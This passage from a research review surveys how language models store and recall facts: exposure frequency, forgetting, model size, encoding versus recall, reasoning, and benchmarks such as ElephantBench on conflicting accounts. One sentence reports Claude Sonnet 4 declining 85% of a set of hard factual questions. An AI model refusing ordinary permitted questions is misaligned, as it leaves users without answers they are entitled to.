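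If the gap between exposures is long enough for R to reach zero, the model loses the gain from each exposure before the next one. Chang and colleagues use the term "learnability threshold" for the longest gap that still allows gains to build up. They hypothesize that most facts in the long tail appear at longer gaps than this. They estimated the threshold by extending the fitted lines, and they expect it to vary between facts, partly because related facts may help the model learn.

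Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, found similar forgetting with mostly real documents. They repeated the last 50 billion tokens of OLMo 2 1B's official training with added scientific papers, Wikipedia pages and forum posts, and compared the result with the original model. They chose each added document by coin toss from a pair of similar ones and left the other out. Training on a document once raised the probability of each of its tokens by only about 2% on average. The gain fell to 68% of its measured peak after 1,000 to 2,000 updates, 39% after 4,000 to 6,000 and 19% after 12,000 to 16,000.

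The peak gain for documents seen early in training was about four times as high as for those seen late, because updates get smaller towards the end of training. But the early documents kept only 21% of their gain, while the late ones kept 82%, so their final gains were almost equal. Measuring only the finished model would have hidden this difference. For papers that the model read between 1 and 32 times, the final gain grew in proportion to the number of exposures, with no sign of a threshold. However, these gains measure how much more predictable a whole document became, and a small rise in predictability falls far short of the ability to state a fact from the document.

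A simple model of memory shows why the rate of exposure can matter more than the total. Gao, Zhang and Sun (2026), in *Learning Under Forgetting*, assume that each exposure strengthens a memory in proportion to what is still missing, while every training step weakens it by a fixed fraction d. If g is the average strengthening rate, which rises with the frequency of exposure, the memory settles at

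strength = g / (g + d)

When g equals d, the memory settles at half its full strength. If the fact is ten times rarer, the memory settles at about 9%, and if it is ten times more common, at about 91%. More training at the same rate brings the memory closer to its level but not above it.

The timing of exposures also affects what a network retains. Gao and colleagues trained a small network to match codes with labels, giving each pair the same number of exposures in every run and changing only when the extra repetitions of certain pairs took place. The network retained 23% of those pairs when the extra repetitions came early and more than 99% when they came late. The late repetitions pushed out the other pairs, whose retention fell from 47% to zero. The researchers have not yet tried this with real language.

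Forgetting could also explain the results of Gu and colleagues. In their 70-million-parameter model, each biography appeared about every 40 steps when biographies made up 80% of the text and about every 150 steps when they made up 20%. A lower share therefore reduced the benefit of using capacity on the biographies and gave the model more time to forget them. Longer training would not fix either problem. The capacity explanation has the advantage of roughly predicting how the threshold changes with model size, but both effects may contribute.

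Batch size, the number of text sequences a model reads per update, could help tell them apart, but the evidence is mixed. When Chang and colleagues cut it from 2,048 to 128, forgetting sped up and the estimated learnability threshold became dozens of times smaller. Gu and colleagues compared batches of 256, 512 and 1,024 and found the same overall pattern in each, with slightly better scores for the smaller batches. They conclude that exposures per token matter, not exposures per step. But they tested a much narrower range than Chang and colleagues did, and they measured final accuracy rather than the speed of forgetting.

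Repeating a small body of text many times doesn't reliably teach a model the facts in it. Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2026), in *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, continued training three finished models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on about 9,000 updated Wikipedia articles. The loss fell with every pass, but scores on factual questions went up and down. The OLMo model peaked at 49% after the second pass and then declined. The models repeatedly learned and forgot facts about well-known people and places, and learned little about obscure ones. In a run of 100 passes on a smaller set of articles, recall peaked between the third and fifth passes and then collapsed. The models also got worse at unrelated tests, so general damage may explain some of the decline. The researchers trained only a small set of added parameters, whereas pretraining updates all of a model's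 parameters.

A model that stops recalling facts may still retain some knowledge of them. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026), researchers trained models on invented biographies and then on new facts alone. Recall of the old facts collapsed, came back as training on the new ones continued, and then declined more slowly. Recall came back without further training on the old facts, so some of the knowledge must have survived the collapse.

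### Counts, shares and larger models

Within a single training run, a fact that appears in twice as many documents as another also has twice its share of the text, so counting exposures and measuring share rank facts in the same order. This is why Kandpal and colleagues could use raw counts to predict which questions a model would get right. The two measures diverge when runs differ in length or in what else they contain.

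Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, compared such runs at a more realistic scale. They trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens of web text and inserted passages, biographies and test questions up to 256 times each. The models memorised a text less well from the same number of copies when the corpus was larger. Models trained on the inserted text only early in training could also forget it. The larger corpus lowered the copies' share of the text and spread them further apart, so this experiment cannot separate the effect of competition for capacity from that of forgetting either.

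Raw counts are most informative when little else competes for the model's capacity. In Allen-Zhu and Li's clean text, ten times as many exposures doubled what a model could store. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, the added documents made up about 0.1% of the text, and their effect grew with the number of copies. A count of 1,000 is much less informative for a small model trained on a vast and varied corpus.

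The thresholds from small models do not apply to large ones. If the power law Gu and colleagues measured held up to 7 billion parameters, 100 times the size of their 70-million-parameter model, the critical mixing ratio for the same biographies would be about 200 times lower, a fraction of one percent. That would help explain how large models learn so much from Wikipedia, which makes up well under 1% of their training text. Gu and colleagues saw similar jumps in models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, but they trained these on only 2 billion and 1 billion tokens. The capacity argument assumes a fully trained model, so these short runs are weak evidence for it.

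General patterns may transfer from small models to large ones better than numbers do. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* describes models with 124 million parameters that learned to answer questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. They first picked the more frequent name, then picked by position in the question, and later gave the right answer. The same three phases appeared in the pretraining of the much larger OLMo models. This is some support for using small experiments to study large models, though the task was comparing countries, not storing facts about them.

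Random facts are also harder to learn than real ones in one respect, because no other text contains clues to where, for example, Gracie Howell works. The models that Nadkarni and colleagues tested may have learned Canada's capital partly from related documents, so real facts may need fewer direct exposures than invented ones.

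## What large models store and what they can recall

Outside researchers cannot count how often a fact appeared in the largest models' training data, as they can with facts about invented people, so they question the finished models instead. Two large studies from 2026 did this and reached conclusions that seem to conflict. Smith and colleagues asked 38 models for scholarly references and estimated that a model would need to be about 30 times larger than any they tested to recall a rare topic well. Calderon and colleagues asked 13 models about facts from Wikipedia and found that the best models already store nearly all of these facts, including the rare ones, but often cannot produce them.

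### Ten references on each of 24 topics

Smith and colleagues asked every model for ten different scholarly references on each topic. They chose four topics from each of six fields, ranging from broad to narrow. The education topics, for example, were education, girls' education, school dropout, and school dropout prevention in rural areas. The researchers used the number of works in the scholarly index OpenAlex that mention a topic in their title or abstract as a proxy for how common it is in training text. The counts range from 8.6 million for energy to 32 for school dropout prevention in rural areas.

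The models produced 8,913 references. An automated service called SourceVerify looked for each one in scholarly databases and compared the details. The title and the identifier (such as a DOI) each carry a weight of 0.25, the authors 0.20, and the year and the journal or publisher 0.15 each. A detail that matches adds its weight, one that contradicts the record subtracts it, and one that the reference leaves out does not count. A reference with the right title, authors and journal, the wrong year and no identifier therefore scores

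(0.25 + 0.20 + 0.15 − 0.15) / (0.25 + 0.20 + 0.15 + 0.15) = 0.60

The researchers multiplied this by 1, 0.5 or 0, depending on how relevant to the topic another language model judged the work to be. They call the result "quality".

Small models mostly made up their references. Llama 3.2 1B gave nine references on political science, and eight were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. Qwen3 8B used only 62 surnames for the first authors of 236 references, and "Smith" appeared in all 24 topics. Larger models did much better. SourceVerify fully confirmed 30% of the references from the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 72% of those from the 405-billion-parameter one.

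### A formula for size and frequency

The researchers fitted a curve to the results of 16 models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, with 1 to 405 billion parameters:

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

Here S is the number of scholarly works on the topic and P is the number of parameters in billions. The paper does not state the unit for P, but with a raw count the formula would give even the smallest model a nearly perfect score. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into one between 0 and 1. It gives 0.5 when x is zero, so setting the bracket to zero shows how common a topic must be for a model to reach half quality:

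| Parameters | Works needed for a quality of 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 8 billion | about 240 million |
| 70 billion | about 220,000 |
| 405 billion | about 780 |

No topic in the study has anywhere near 240 million works. By this formula, a model has to be about twice as large to do equally well on a topic with a tenth as many works.

The largest model of known size in the study was DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters. The formula gives it 0.91 on climate change, which has 1.2 million works, and 0.56 on rural dropout prevention, which has 32. Its actual scores were 0.90 and 0.43. To find the size that would raise the lower score to 0.90, note that σ(2.20) is about 0.90 and log₁₀ 32 is about 1.505:

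log₁₀ P = (5.19 + 2.20 − 0.46 × 1.505) / 1.48 ≈ 4.52

That is about 33 trillion parameters. Smith and colleagues put the figure at about 50 trillion. Rounding in the published coefficients does not explain the difference, since it could raise the answer only to about 35 trillion.

Neither number deserves much weight. The coefficient 1.48 has a standard error of 0.09, and changing it by that much while holding the others fixed moves the answer from 18 trillion to 65 trillion. The formula also comes from models with at most 405 billion parameters. The contrast between climate change and rural dropout prevention is not typical of DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose quality had almost no correlation with the number of works across all 24 topics (0.02, compared with a median of 0.55 for all the models).

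### Signal and noise

Smith and colleagues explain the formula with an idea called superposition. A model represents concepts as directions in a space with many dimensions. When it has more concepts than dimensions, the directions must overlap, so reading out one concept also picks up a little of the others:

readout = the concept's own signal + interference from other concepts

Two random directions in a space of N dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√N, which is 0.1 for 100 dimensions and 0.01 for 10,000. A larger model has more dimensions, so the concepts it stores interfere less with each other. A concept that appears in more text has a stronger signal, and the model recalls it when that signal is stronger than the interference.

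If the signal grows as a power of frequency and the number of dimensions grows as a power of model size, then the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio is a weighted sum of log P and log S, the same form as the expression inside the brackets.

Gu and colleagues instead proposed that a model leaves out a rare fact because it can reduce its loss more by storing something else. In the superposition account, the model may store the fact faintly but be unable to recall it because of interference from other concepts. The reference scores cannot be used to tell which account is right, because they reflect only the combined effect of several assumed powers, and the researchers chose the logistic curve partly for convenience.

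The citation counts of the papers that models recalled correctly are better evidence that frequency matters, because a much-cited paper appears in many reference lists. Larger models also recalled less-cited papers. The median citation count was 2,419 for the papers that Llama 3.1 8B recalled and 806 for those that the 405-billion-parameter version recalled.

### What the formula leaves out

Model size alone explains 42% of the variation in quality, and adding topic counts raises that to 60%. Much of the rest comes from differences in training. Two Llama models with 70 billion parameters scored 0.61 and 0.45. Among models with 8 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 scored 0.32 and Qwen3 scored 0.05.

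The number of works on a topic is roughly the number of possible right answers. A model asked about education can choose the ten most famous of nearly six million works. For rural dropout prevention, it can choose from only 32, plus any related works that the judge accepts. The narrow topic would be harder even if the model had learned every paper equally well.

All the topics and references were in English, and the results may not apply to other kinds of facts. The lead author, Matthew Smith, is a co-founder of SourceVerify. His four co-authors evaluated the service without using his ratings. SourceVerify's verdicts matched those of human reviewers 94.4% of the time. It never accepted a fake reference as real, but it failed to confirm 17 real ones. If it misses obscure papers more often than famous ones, it makes rare topics look harder than they are.

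### Testing storage and recall separately

An invented reference does not show whether the model failed to store the real one or failed to recall it. Calderon and colleagues applied their separate tests of encoding and recall to 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles. One is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of the band Friends Again. For this fact, the tests work as follows:

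1. For encoding, the model continues the article from the point where Paterson's name belongs. In a second version, the same text ends with a question about the bassist's name.
2. For recall, the model answers four questions without the article. Two ask for the bassist and two for the band.
3. The researchers put each question to the model eight times. The model passes if more than half of the answers that a grader can mark as right or wrong are right.
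4. The fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of the two encoding tests. It counts as known only if the model passes all four recall questions.

Here are the results for six of the 13 models, as percentages of all the facts. Reasoning means that the model writes out intermediate text before it answers:

| Model | Encoded | Known without reasoning | Known with or without reasoning |
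|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 98.1 | 72.4 | 87.7 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.8 | 84.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1 | 57.0 | 75.9 |
| Gemma3-27B | 76.4 | 36.8 | 45.8 |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.9 | 10.5 | 14.6 |
| Gemma3-1B | 14.3 | 1.0 | 1.9 |

The researchers compared facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages with facts from the least-viewed fifth to see how rarity affects encoding and recall. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones, a gap of 5 points. Without reasoning, it recalled 84.6% of the encoded popular facts and 63.3% of the encoded rare ones, a gap of 21 points.

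Multiplying these figures shows that Gemini-3-Pro had stored and could recall about 84% of the popular facts and 60% of the rare ones. If it recalled stored rare facts as well as stored popular ones, the figure for rare facts would be about 80%. Weak recall therefore accounts for about 20 points of the 24-point gap, and missing storage for about 4.

The scoring rule exaggerates this contrast, because a model needs to pass only one of two encoding tests but all four recall questions. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of passing any question about a popular fact, whether it tests encoding or recall, and an 85% chance for a rare fact. If the results were independent, the model would pass at least one encoding test for 99.8% of popular facts and 97.8% of rare ones, but all four recall questions for only 81% and 52%. The rule alone would turn the same 10-point difference into a gap of 2 points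 in encoding and 29 in recall.

Answers about the same fact are not independent, so the actual distortion is smaller. GPT-5's results also suggest that the recall problem is real, because it failed to recall 17% of its encoded facts even on the two direct questions, where the correct answer is the same name as in the encoding tests.

It did even worse on the reverse questions, such as which band Paterson formed, failing on 26% of them. When given four possible answers, however, most models did no worse on reverse questions than on direct ones, and could recognise the band even when they could not name it unprompted.

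The larger Gemma3 models tested by Calderon and colleagues recalled a much higher share of the facts they had stored. Without reasoning, the model with 1 billion parameters recalled about 6% of its stored facts, the one with 4 billion recalled 24%, and the one with 27 billion recalled 47%. This fits the finding of Smith and colleagues that recall improves with size. Calderon and colleagues nevertheless argue that larger models store more facts but do not necessarily recall them better, and point out that stored facts the model could not recall made up a growing share of errors as the models got larger.

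### Facts that post-training hides

Some recall failures may start after pretraining. In *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, Khalil and Mourad (2026) compared models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. In one test, models gave the areas of places such as lakes, and answers within 5% of the true value counted as correct. Before assistant training, Gemma-3-27B got 88 of 100 places right when completing sentences such as "The total area of Vygozero is". The assistant version got 59 right in a chat and 58 when completing the same kind of sentence.

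The researchers sampled each model's answers several times. The right area appeared at least once for 95 places before assistant training but only 69 after it. The loss varies by model, and the older Gemma-2-27B lost only 8 points of accuracy.

These results make it harder to separate encoding from recall. Calderon and colleagues conclude that an assistant has not encoded a fact if it fails to complete a passage. But the model may have learned the fact in pretraining, then lost it or lost access to it in later training. Because their encoding scores measure the finished assistant, they may understate what it learned in pretraining.

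Assistants may also decline to answer. Li found that Claude Sonnet 4 refused 85% of one group of hard factual questions, while the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 15%. Across all the questions, Sonnet 4 scored 51% and 3.7 Sonnet scored 73%. The test counted refusals as wrong answers, so Sonnet 4 may know just as much despite its lower score.

### Reasoning before answering

Surprisingly, reasoning helps models recall facts that don't need to be worked out, such as the name of a band's bassist. With reasoning, Gemini-3-Pro's recall of encoded facts rose from 63.3% to 83.4% for rare pages and from 84.6% to 95.9% for popular ones, narrowing the gap from 21 points to 12.5.

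Calderon and colleagues found that, in models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that the models had encoded but could not recall directly. It recovered less than 20% of the facts they had not encoded, so most of the benefit probably comes from better access to stored facts. The four Gemma3 models were not trained to reason. When the researchers told them to reason step by step, three of them gave the right answer at least once on more questions, but gave it less consistently.

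Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, identified two reasons why reasoning helps models recall facts. The first is that a model performs more computation when it produces more text, even if the text is meaningless. They replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the same length. On a set of hard factual questions, the model got 20.6% right without reasoning, 26.2% with the filler and 27.9% with real reasoning. Using the sentence once helped less, and adding filler beyond about 2,000 tokens made results worse.

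The second reason is that related facts can help the model recall the missing one. The model could not name the tenth king of Nepal without reasoning, but with reasoning it listed the kings in order and arrived at Birendra. The researchers then turned reasoning off and gave the model facts from that list, leaving out the answer, and it answered correctly. When they replaced the facts with meaningless text of similar length, it named the seventh king.

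The method can also lead the model to a wrong answer, because the related facts come from the same unreliable memory. When every fact in the reasoning was correct, the final answer was right 41% of the time, compared with 26% when at least one was false. Part of this difference arises because hard questions lead to both more false statements in the reasoning and more wrong answers. Comparing attempts at the same question reduced the difference but did not eliminate it.

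Models may not yet reason in the best way for recalling facts. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (Ma and Hewitt, 2026) found that reasoning models did better on trivia when told to think step by step, an instruction they don't need for mathematics or coding. Training that rewarded correct answers also improved their recall.

Reasoning seems to help less with the rarest facts. Li divided 1,400 questions into seven levels of obscurity, according to which of six increasingly capable models could answer them. Across 30 comparisons of the same model with and without reasoning, reasoning raised scores by an average of 2.3 percentage points. The benefit was largest at the third and fourth levels and disappeared at the seventh, which contained the questions none of the six models could answer.

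Smith and colleagues' reference test also gives little sign that reasoning helps. With reasoning, the quality score of Qwen3 8B rose from 0.05 to 0.11, but the 14B version's score fell from 0.23 to 0.17 and the 32B version's from 0.29 to 0.21. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, scored 0.63, while DeepSeek V3, which has the same number of parameters, scored 0.75. If these models had stored many of the references they failed to give, reasoning should have recovered some of them. But all four reasoning models are fairly old, and R1 and V3 differ in other ways too, so this is weak evidence about newer models.

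### How the two results fit together

Both studies found that models recall rare things less well than common ones. They seem to conflict only because Calderon and colleagues also measured encoding, which Smith and colleagues did not. A model that invents a paper on rural dropout prevention might still complete the title of a real paper on the topic when given the first half.

Completing a passage is also much easier than producing a reference. In the encoding test, the model receives a median of about 100 words of the original article and must fill in one name or date, whereas in the reference test it receives only a topic and must give a real work's authors, year, title and publisher.

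The facts may not be equally rare either. A Wikipedia page with few readers can have many copies elsewhere on the web, and developers are likely to favour Wikipedia when they choose training text. The facts also came from opening paragraphs, which tend to contain information that other sources repeat. By contrast, a paper on a narrow topic may appear in the training text only as an entry in a few reference lists. Calderon and colleagues, who used page views as a proxy for frequency, expect a direct count would show larger differences between rare and common facts.

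Researchers could help settle whether models have stored the papers they never list by giving a model a real abstract, or a passage that cites the paper, and seeing whether it can complete the title. If models passed this test, better recall could improve their answers. If they failed, they would need more exposures to the papers, more parameters or a way to look the papers up.

### Newer models and rarer facts

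Li tested newer models than either study but did not separate encoding from recall. With all seven levels of obscurity weighted equally, GPT-5.5 scored 82.6% and Claude Fable 5 scored 80.5%. At the most obscure level, the best models scored only 22% to 28%, and some of their correct answers were probably lucky guesses.

A tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 points. In a comparison of 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, newer models did not score measurably higher than older ones of the same size. If recall is the main obstacle, better training could in principle have raised scores without making models larger, but in that period it mostly did not, at least on these questions.

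In an independent check, *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) examined an earlier version of the work, which also estimated how many parameters closed models have. They found a scoring error and judged about 9% of the questions ambiguous or wrong. After corrections, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion, but they still found no improvement over time in any variation they tried. Li has since changed the scoring and removed many of the faulty questions, and now gives wide ranges for the sizes of closed models.

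### Facts outside Wikipedia

The finding that models encode 95% to 98% of facts does not extend to facts that Wikipedia leaves out. *CLADE* (2026) gives an idea of the difference by testing Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, on 1,800 links between drugs and diseases. The model got 65.7% of the links right when the drug's Wikipedia article stated them and 32.0% when it did not.

The accuracy gap between facts that Wikipedia states and facts it omits appears within each kind of fact, so it is not fully explained by Wikipedia omitting kinds that are harder to learn. Wikipedia rarely lists the diseases for which a drug is unsafe, for example, and the model did badly on those whether or not they were listed. But for approved uses of a drug, accuracy was also higher when the article named the disease (84%) than when it did not (44%). Facts that Wikipedia states are probably also more common elsewhere,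 so this comparison does not show that the Wikipedia articles themselves caused the higher accuracy.

A fact can be hard to recall even when its subject is famous. Li compared how often models could name an institution or place with how often they could give the year it was founded or opened. For subjects with articles in one to five language editions of Wikipedia, the models gave the right name 30% of the time and the right year 26% of the time. For subjects with articles in 16 or more editions, the figures were 73% and 47%. Few of the many texts that name a famous bridge give the year it opened. Founding years of towns were especially hard for models, probably because a town's Wikipedia article often gives the year only in its history section.

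The same pattern holds for computer scientists. No researcher with fewer than 50 citations was recognized by more than 15% of the models, but many with over 10,000 were recognized by fewer than a quarter. Citations and a related measure, the h-index, explained only about 35% of the differences in recognition. Models recognized researchers whose names are attached to widely used software much more often than their citations would predict, perhaps because tutorials and documentation repeat the names.

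## When sources give two accounts of the same fact

Most tests of factual memory accept a single answer, so a model can get full marks by learning only the most common version of a disputed fact. Pan and colleagues built ElephantBench to test whether models can also recall the less common version. Each of its 1,094 questions has two documented answers, and the models must answer from memory.

### Building questions from rejected web pages

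Pan and colleagues started with web pages that a standard quality filter had rejected. They expected these pages to contain rare facts that developers are unlikely to repeat deliberately in training. They turned the pages into questions in three steps:

1. A language model gave each page a topic label. A program then paired pages with the same label, as well as pages with different labels that mentioned the same person, place or event.
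2. The language model read both pages in each pair and decided whether they agreed about a specific fact, disagreed about it or discussed different things. Two pages disagreed only if they gave the same detail of the same subject values that could not both be true.
3. The researchers sampled 4,127 disagreements. For each one, another model, GPT-5.6-Sol, wrote a question that named the subject and a question that only described it.

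One of the questions is "What birth date was reported for Mother Teresa?" The matching question describes her as the Albanian-born nun who founded the Missionaries of Charity and received the 1979 Nobel Peace Prize. The accepted answers to both are 26 and 27 August 1910.

This produced 8,254 candidate questions, which went through three checks. A language model checked that the source pages stated both answers. A second model searched the web for independent, authoritative support for each answer. Three of the researchers then looked for mismatched subjects, unsupported answers and questions that gave the answer away. Only 13% of the candidates passed, and these came from 402 separate disagreements, so there are often several questions about the same disagreement.

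### The instructions and the scores

The instructions required each model to answer only from its training, in at most three sentences. If it recalled that reputable sources differed, it was to "state all the values you recall and briefly note that sources disagree". If it recalled only one value, it was to give that one, and if it recalled none, to say so instead of guessing.

An omission is more telling because these instructions told the models to mention disagreements. Chatbot users seldom ask for every reported version, so the scores probably overstate how often they see the second account.

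GPT-5.6-Sol graded the answers. For Mother Teresa's birth date, the grades work like this:

| Answer | Grade |
|---|---|
| 26 August, though some sources give 27 August | Complete recall |
| 26 August | Partial recall |
| 28 August | Failed recall |
| Either 26 or 28 August | Failed recall |
| I don't know | Failed recall |

Of the 32 models, 18 gave both dates, 13 gave only one, and 1 failed. The answers with both dates typically explained that she was born on 26 August and baptised on 27 August, which she regarded as her true birthday. The grader counts this explanation as covering both accounts.

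GPT-5.6-Sol wrote the questions, graded the answers and took the test itself, which could have biased the results in its favour. But it came only fifth, and its grades matched those of human graders for 90% to 93% of the answers from four leading models.

### Knowing only one version

These are the results for nine of the models, as percentages of all questions:

| Model | Complete | Partial | Failed |
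|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 52.4 | 45.3 | 2.4 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 50.4 | 47.4 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.2 | 47.2 | 2.7 |
| Claude-Opus-4.8 | 44.2 | 50.5 | 5.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 32.0 | 64.1 | 3.9 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 32.3 | 59.2 | 8.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 19.5 | 55.5 | 25.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.3 | 46.3 | 41.5 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 1.7 | 17.0 | 81.4 |

The best models almost always gave at least one accepted answer, but they left out the other on nearly half the questions. As the Qwen3.5 models grew from 2 billion to 397 billion parameters, the share of questions on which they gave only one of the two answers rose from 17% to 59%. The small model gave neither answer on most questions, so this rise doesn't show that larger models are more one-sided. Among responses with at least one accepted answer, the share that gave both rose from 9% to 35%.

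Size does not explain all the differences, however. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has about four times as many parameters as the largest Qwen3.5 model but gave both accounts about equally often.

Reasoning before answering raised complete recall by 14 percentage points for GPT-5.6-Sol, but by less than 5 points for the Qwen3.5 models with 9 billion or more parameters. The two smallest Qwen3.5 models did slightly worse with reasoning. For example, the 2-billion-parameter model gave both 1817 and 1818 as possible birth years for Frederick Douglass without reasoning, but only 1818 with it. Pan and colleagues suggest that reasoning can suppress the less familiar account in small models, but the declines are only about seven questions for one model and four for the other, so they may be due to chance.

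On 206 questions, none of the 32 models gave both accounts. One was how many members of New Zealand's parliament voted for a same-sex marriage bill at its first reading (78 in one source, 80 in another). Another was whether an Italian court gave the designers Domenico Dolce and Stefano Gabbana an active or a suspended prison sentence. At least one model gave both accounts on each of the other 888 questions, but no single model did so on more than about 570.

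### Counting the pages behind each account

To see whether frequency explains the omissions, Pan and colleagues counted the web pages supporting each account in a public collection of web text. They left out the pages they had used to build the question. The account with more pages is the majority account, and the other is the minority account.

Page counts vary enormously, so the researchers took the logarithm of one plus each count. They then rescaled the results so that one unit equals one standard deviation, a measure of how much the values typically vary. Calling the rescaled counts z_maj and z_min, they fitted the equation

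Y = α + β_maj z_maj + β_min z_min + ε

Here Y is the share of models with a given result on a question, such as complete recall, and ε is the part that the page counts do not explain. The coefficient β_min estimates how Y changes when the minority account has one standard deviation more exposure and the majority account has the same amount as before. These are the estimates, in percentage points:

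| One standard deviation more exposure for | Complete | Partial | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The majority account | −4.0 | +14.2 | −10.2 |
| The minority account | +15.1 | −15.4 | +0.3 |

When more pages give the majority account, models fail less often and give more partial answers, which suggests that they learn the fact but mostly in its common version. When more pages give the minority account, models give complete answers more often and partial ones less often, while their failure rate hardly changes.

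These figures do not show that adding pages would improve recall. The counts come from one public collection, and each developer selects and repeats text differently. Minority accounts with many supporting pages also differ in other ways from those with few. A date that appears on only one page may be a typing error that a model should ignore, but when many pages give a minority date, some of them probably explain why the dates differ. A model could learn more about the disagreement from one biography that explains Mother Teresa's birth and baptism than from many pages that each state one date.

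The results for different kinds of disagreement fit this alternative explanation. Models gave both accounts for 38.9% of questions where sources had measured or estimated something differently, but for 18.0% where reports simply contradicted each other. Researchers could test the explanation directly by adding pages with the minority account to a corpus and retraining the model, much as Nadkarni and colleagues changed the documents supporting ordinary facts.

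### How a common fact can hide a rarer one

A model can also fail to give a rare answer because a related, more common one overrides it. Zhang, Li and colleagues call this knowledge overshadowing in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025). When they asked a Qwen chat model for a very famous African researcher in machine learning, it named Yoshua Bengio, who is Canadian. The phrase "machine learning" is so strongly associated with Bengio that the word "African" had too little effect on the answer.

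To measure the effect, they use two groups of statements that share most of their words. In the common group, a cue such as one name leads to answer A. In the rare group, a different cue leads to answer B. They compare how often the model gives answer A after each cue:

R = p(A | shared words and rare cue) / p(A | shared words and common cue)

When R is 0, the model never gives the common answer to the rare question. When R is 1, it gives the common answer equally often to both questions, as if the cue made no difference.

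If the corpus contains m common statements for every n rare ones, their relative popularity is P = m/n. Zhang and colleagues found that

R = α log(P / P_c)

where α and P_c are constants estimated from the results. Increasing the ratio from 2:1 to 20:1 therefore adds as much to R as increasing it from 10:1 to 100:1. The formula can hold only over a limited range, since it gives a negative R when P is below P_c.

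R also rises with the logarithm of model size and with the logarithm of the prompt's length relative to the cue's. In "A famous singer in North Korea is", the cue "singer" is one of seven tokens, so the relative length is 7. A longer prompt around the same cue makes the model more likely to answer as if the cue were absent.

The researchers estimated these relationships by training models on random sequences of tokens, with ratios from 2:1 to 100:1. They then used the relationships to predict errors in models fine-tuned on English questions, mostly about invented facts. In one training set, five events took place in Dubai and a sixth in Istanbul, and the models tended to answer "Dubai" whatever the event. The predicted error rates were off by an average of 8% of the actual rate, or 4 percentage points for an actual rate of 50%.

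The evidence from ordinary pretraining is much more limited, consisting of five example prompts for OLMo-7B, whose corpus is public. These examples illustrate the idea but do not test the formula. In one, the model was asked for famous homosexual marriages and included Barack and Michelle Obama in its answer. The researchers counted 15,446 mentions of heterosexual marriage in the corpus and 4,045 of homosexual marriage.

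Whether larger models overshadow more depends on when training stops. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky*, trained models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters on similar random sequences and measured R after every pass through the data. R often rose to nearly 100% early in training and later fell to zero. It peaked sooner and fell faster in larger models, while a larger dataset slowed the fall.

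Huang and colleagues attribute this to a change in where the loss comes from. At first, the common statements account for most of the loss, so training mainly improves the model's predictions for them. Once the model has learned them, the rare statements account for more of the remaining loss, and training begins to correct the model's errors on those. In real pretraining, a model may see a rare fact too few times to reach this second stage.

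Overshadowing involves two questions with different right answers, whereas each ElephantBench question has two accepted answers. The two problems can overlap when the rarer answer depends on a detail, such as which calendar a date uses. ElephantBench lists Leo Tolstoy's birth date as both 28 August 1828, in the calendar Russia used then, and 9 September 1828, in the modern one. If someone asks for the date in the old calendar, a model that gives too little weight to those words may answer with the more familiar date.

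The model may still have stored the rare answer. Zhang and colleagues compared a model's predictions for the full prompt with its predictions after they had removed the neglected cue. They then favoured answers that the cue had made more probable:

score(answer) = log p(answer | full prompt) − log p(answer | prompt without the cue)

With no further training, this raised the accuracy of Llama-2-7B on a test made of random sequences from 20.8% to 46.8%.

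### Storing two accounts but stating one

A partial answer on ElephantBench does not show whether the model has stored the missing account. *Where Knowledge Collides* (Pham, Borkakoty and Hou, 2026) examines the internals of models trained on both versions of a fact. The researchers trained four models with 1 billion to 4 billion parameters on biographies of 2,000 invented people, half of whom had a second biography that gave a different university or employer. They also trained a copy of each model without the second biographies.

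In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, both versions of the model became more certain of their answer until about layer 40. After that, the version without conflicts kept becoming more certain, while the version with conflicts gave more probability to competing answers. This suggests that the version with conflicts had stored both accounts and that they competed in its last few layers.

When a model gave the second biography's answer, the researchers then replaced the activity in one late layer with that of the conflict-free copy. In the layer where this worked best, it switched the answer to the first biography's version in 21% to 67% of cases, depending on the model. With a dataset based on real-world facts, it did so in 14% to 43% of cases, so conflicts between invented biographies may be simpler than real ones.

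Models can give several answers in a row. Yan and Jia (2025), in *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, studied questions such as which cities are in a country, and found that a model raises the probability of all the answers, then lowers the probability of those it has already written. The same process could let a model state a second date after the first. But if its memory of the second date is weak, the model may be more likely to end its answer than to give that date.

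Which account a model favours depends on the kind of text each appears in, as well as how often each appears. *Formality is Favored* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on conflicting biographies of invented people, with five texts for each version. The model gave the newspaper-style version a higher probability than the novel-style version in 63.9% of comparisons, and favoured correctly spelled texts over misspelled ones in 59.5%. A model with no preference would score 50% on both.

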